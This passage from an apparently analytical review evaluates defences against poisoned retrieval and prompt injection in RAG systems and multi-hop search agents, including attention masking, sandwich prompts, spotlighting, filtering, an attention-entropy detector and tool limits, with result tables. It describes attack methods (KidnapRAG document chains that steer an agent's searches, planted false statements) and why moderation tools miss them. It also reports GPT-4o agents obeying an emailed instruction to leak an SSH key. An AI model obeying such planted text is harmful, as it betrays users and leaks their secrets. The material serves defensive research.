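| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.68 / 0.15 | 0.41 / 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 0.66 / 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.69 |
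| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.41 / 0.57 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.37 |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.37 |

With five passages, SDAG lowered the ASR by 24 to 27 percentage points on all three datasets. Because the ASR was higher on HotpotQA to begin with, this prevented only 40% of successful attacks there, compared with 57% on TriviaQA and 59% on Natural Questions. More passages made little difference on HotpotQA with ordinary attention but helped considerably with SDAG, which stops the planted statement from affecting the additional passages.

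A separate analysis supports the proposed mechanism. When ordinary attention had let the planted text influence the model's representations of the genuine passages, the model was less likely to produce the correct answer from those representations.

Dekel and colleagues take the HotpotQA results as a sign that SDAG does not prevent the model from combining documents. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that SDAG resists false statements. Under attack, accuracy can rise because the model relies less on the planted passage, even if it also becomes worse at joining facts. On HotpotQA with five passages, the ASR fell by 27 points while accuracy rose by only eight, which means that many of the attacker's answers were replaced by other wrong answers. The comparison without an attack is more relevant. In that comparison, SDAG reduced accuracy until the researchers briefly fine-tuned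 the model to work with the new attention pattern. None of the three datasets requires multi-hop reasoning as strictly as MuSiQue.

The protection also weakens when there are more planted passages. With two planted passages out of five, SDAG lowered the ASR on HotpotQA only from 0.77 to 0.63. Combining it with RAGDefender lowered the ASR to 0.28, but accuracy was 0.18, slightly below the 0.21 with RAGDefender alone.

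The planted texts contained no commands, so the experiment does not show how SDAG handles injected instructions. An instruction could still influence the answer directly, since the generated tokens can attend to every passage. SDAG also requires control of the model's attention, which customers of most commercial services do not have.

### Marking retrieved text as data

An operator can keep the retrieved passages and try to make clear to the model which text comes from the user. A sandwich prompt repeats the user's task after the retrieved text, so that a planted command is not the last instruction the model reads. With spotlighting, the operator alters the retrieved text, for example by placing a special character between words, and tells the model to treat the altered text as information only.

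Choi and colleagues applied the sandwich prompt and spotlighting, and separately RAGDefender, at every search of their agents. The two prompts worked well against single commands. With Qwen2.5-32B on MuSiQue, the sandwich prompt lowered the ASR of Fake Completion from 0.61 to 0.14 and spotlighting lowered it to 0.05, while RAGDefender lowered it only to 0.48. Spotlighting did not help against PoisonedRAG's false statements, which the model may still treat as information. The ASR of these statements with Llama on HotpotQA stayed at 0.08.

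KidnapRAG's chain of documents was harder to stop. The first four rows below give its ASR on HotpotQA, and the last row gives the average across all four models and all three multi-hop datasets.

| Model | No defence | Sandwich prompt | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReAct | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ReAct | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| QwQ-32B, WebThinker | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
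| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WebThinker | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average, all datasets | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Sandwich prompts did not protect Llama on any dataset. The ASR rose from 0.64 to 0.66 on HotpotQA, from 0.78 to 0.84 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.73 on 2WikiMultihopQA, though with 100 questions per dataset, these rises could be due to chance. Repeating the user's question may do little against a document that presents its recommended search as a way to answer that question.

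RAGDefender had a similar problem with Qwen, whose ASR was seven or eight points higher on each dataset. When the five versions of a planted document fill all five places, a filter has no genuine passage to keep.

A lower ASR did not always mean better answers. Spotlighting reduced Llama's ASR on HotpotQA from 0.64 to 0.22, but Llama's accuracy also fell, from 0.20 under attack without a defence to 0.11. Its normal accuracy was 0.75. The agent probably still followed many of the recommended searches and only refused the command at the end. QwQ with RAGDefender recovered much better, with an ASR of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.67, close to its normal 0.71.

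OpenAI's moderation tool had caught the single commands in nearly all the ReAct records, but for chain attacks it flagged none of the ReAct records and only 3% to 6% of the QwQ records. Choi and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to the harmless-looking searches before the final command. This explanation seems incomplete, because the last document contains the same harmful phrase as the single commands. A tool that looks for harmful content is also a poor defence against an attacker who wants a wrong answer that looks harmless.

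### Detecting an attack from the model's attention

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, look for signs of an attack in how the model reads. Their detector, D-SCAN, measures how much attention the generated answer pays to each retrieved passage, adjusted for the passage's length. If $w_k$ is passage $k$'s share of this attention and there are $K$ passages, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\log w_k$$

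is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. With five equal shares, $H$ is 1.61. If one passage takes 60% and the others 10% each, it falls to 1.23. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when planted text was present, and trained a simple classifier on this and related measures.

D-SCAN was tested in August 2026 on all three multi-hop datasets. Half of the cases were attacked, and in those, false statements from PoisonedRAG replaced two of the five passages. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked case a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 here combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks that raised an alarm.

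| Dataset | D-SCAN, ten answers per question, AUC / F1 | D-SCAN, one answer, AUC / F1 | Asking Qwen2.5-7B, AUC / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| MuSiQue | 0.91 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

D-SCAN had the highest scores of any method in the test, but only when the system generated ten answers per question. With one answer, its F1 was lower on every dataset than that of a small language model asked to spot the poisoning. Because the test was balanced, a detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.67.

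The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but F1 limits what it can be. With equal numbers of attacked and clean cases, a detector that catches a share $t$ of attacks and falsely flags a share $f$ of clean cases has

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1+t+f}$$

With the HotpotQA score of 0.78, a check that caught 80% of attacks would also flag about 26% of clean cases. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. If the check ran after each of four searches and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm for about 70% of clean questions.

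Scores were lowest on HotpotQA, perhaps because a genuine answer that comes from one passage also concentrates the model's attention. Sub-queries often ask for a single fact, so the detector could have the same problem inside an agent. Ren and colleagues did not test agents or injected instructions.

### Checking whether the searches fit together

A defence for an agent could examine the whole sequence of searches. Choi and colleagues name estimates of each source's credibility and checks of consistency between reasoning steps as defences they did not test. In their orchid example, a consistency check might flag that a quotation by an unknown person has nothing to do with two plants.

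The check would have to distinguish a planted detour from a normal bridge entity. Like the invented name, "Sam Nujoma" does not occur in the question about Namibia's first president, so a rule that rejected new names would stop the agent from answering. The planted document supplies the invented name, so the attack would still get through if the rule accepted any name found in a retrieved passage.

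Requiring several passages to support a name would be stricter, but KidnapRAG plants five versions of every document, so the check would need to confirm that the passages come from independent sources. It could also reject a genuine but obscure link that appears in only one passage.

A useful check needs new evidence from another search or source. Asking the model the same question again is no substitute, because the model can be consistently and confidently wrong about the passages it already has. Ren and colleagues found that ten answers generated from poisoned passages agreed with each other more closely than ten generated from clean ones, and that the model assigned higher probabilities to the answers from poisoned passages.

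### Limiting what an obeyed instruction can do

An operator can also restrict the tools a model can use, on the assumption that it will sometimes obey a planted command. This defence does not depend on recognising the planted text. In the email experiment by Chang and colleagues, a team of GPT-4o agents ran a program that sent out an SSH key. Agents without permission to run programs could not have done this, and requiring the user to approve each program would have given the user a chance to stop it.

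They do not protect the answer itself, which needs no special permission. KidnapRAG uses only the search tool, which a multi-hop agent needs. A limit of three searches would have interrupted the orchid attack, which took six, but the shortest version of the chain needs only two and still had an average ASR of 0.35. The same limit could also leave the agent too few searches for a genuine four-hop question.
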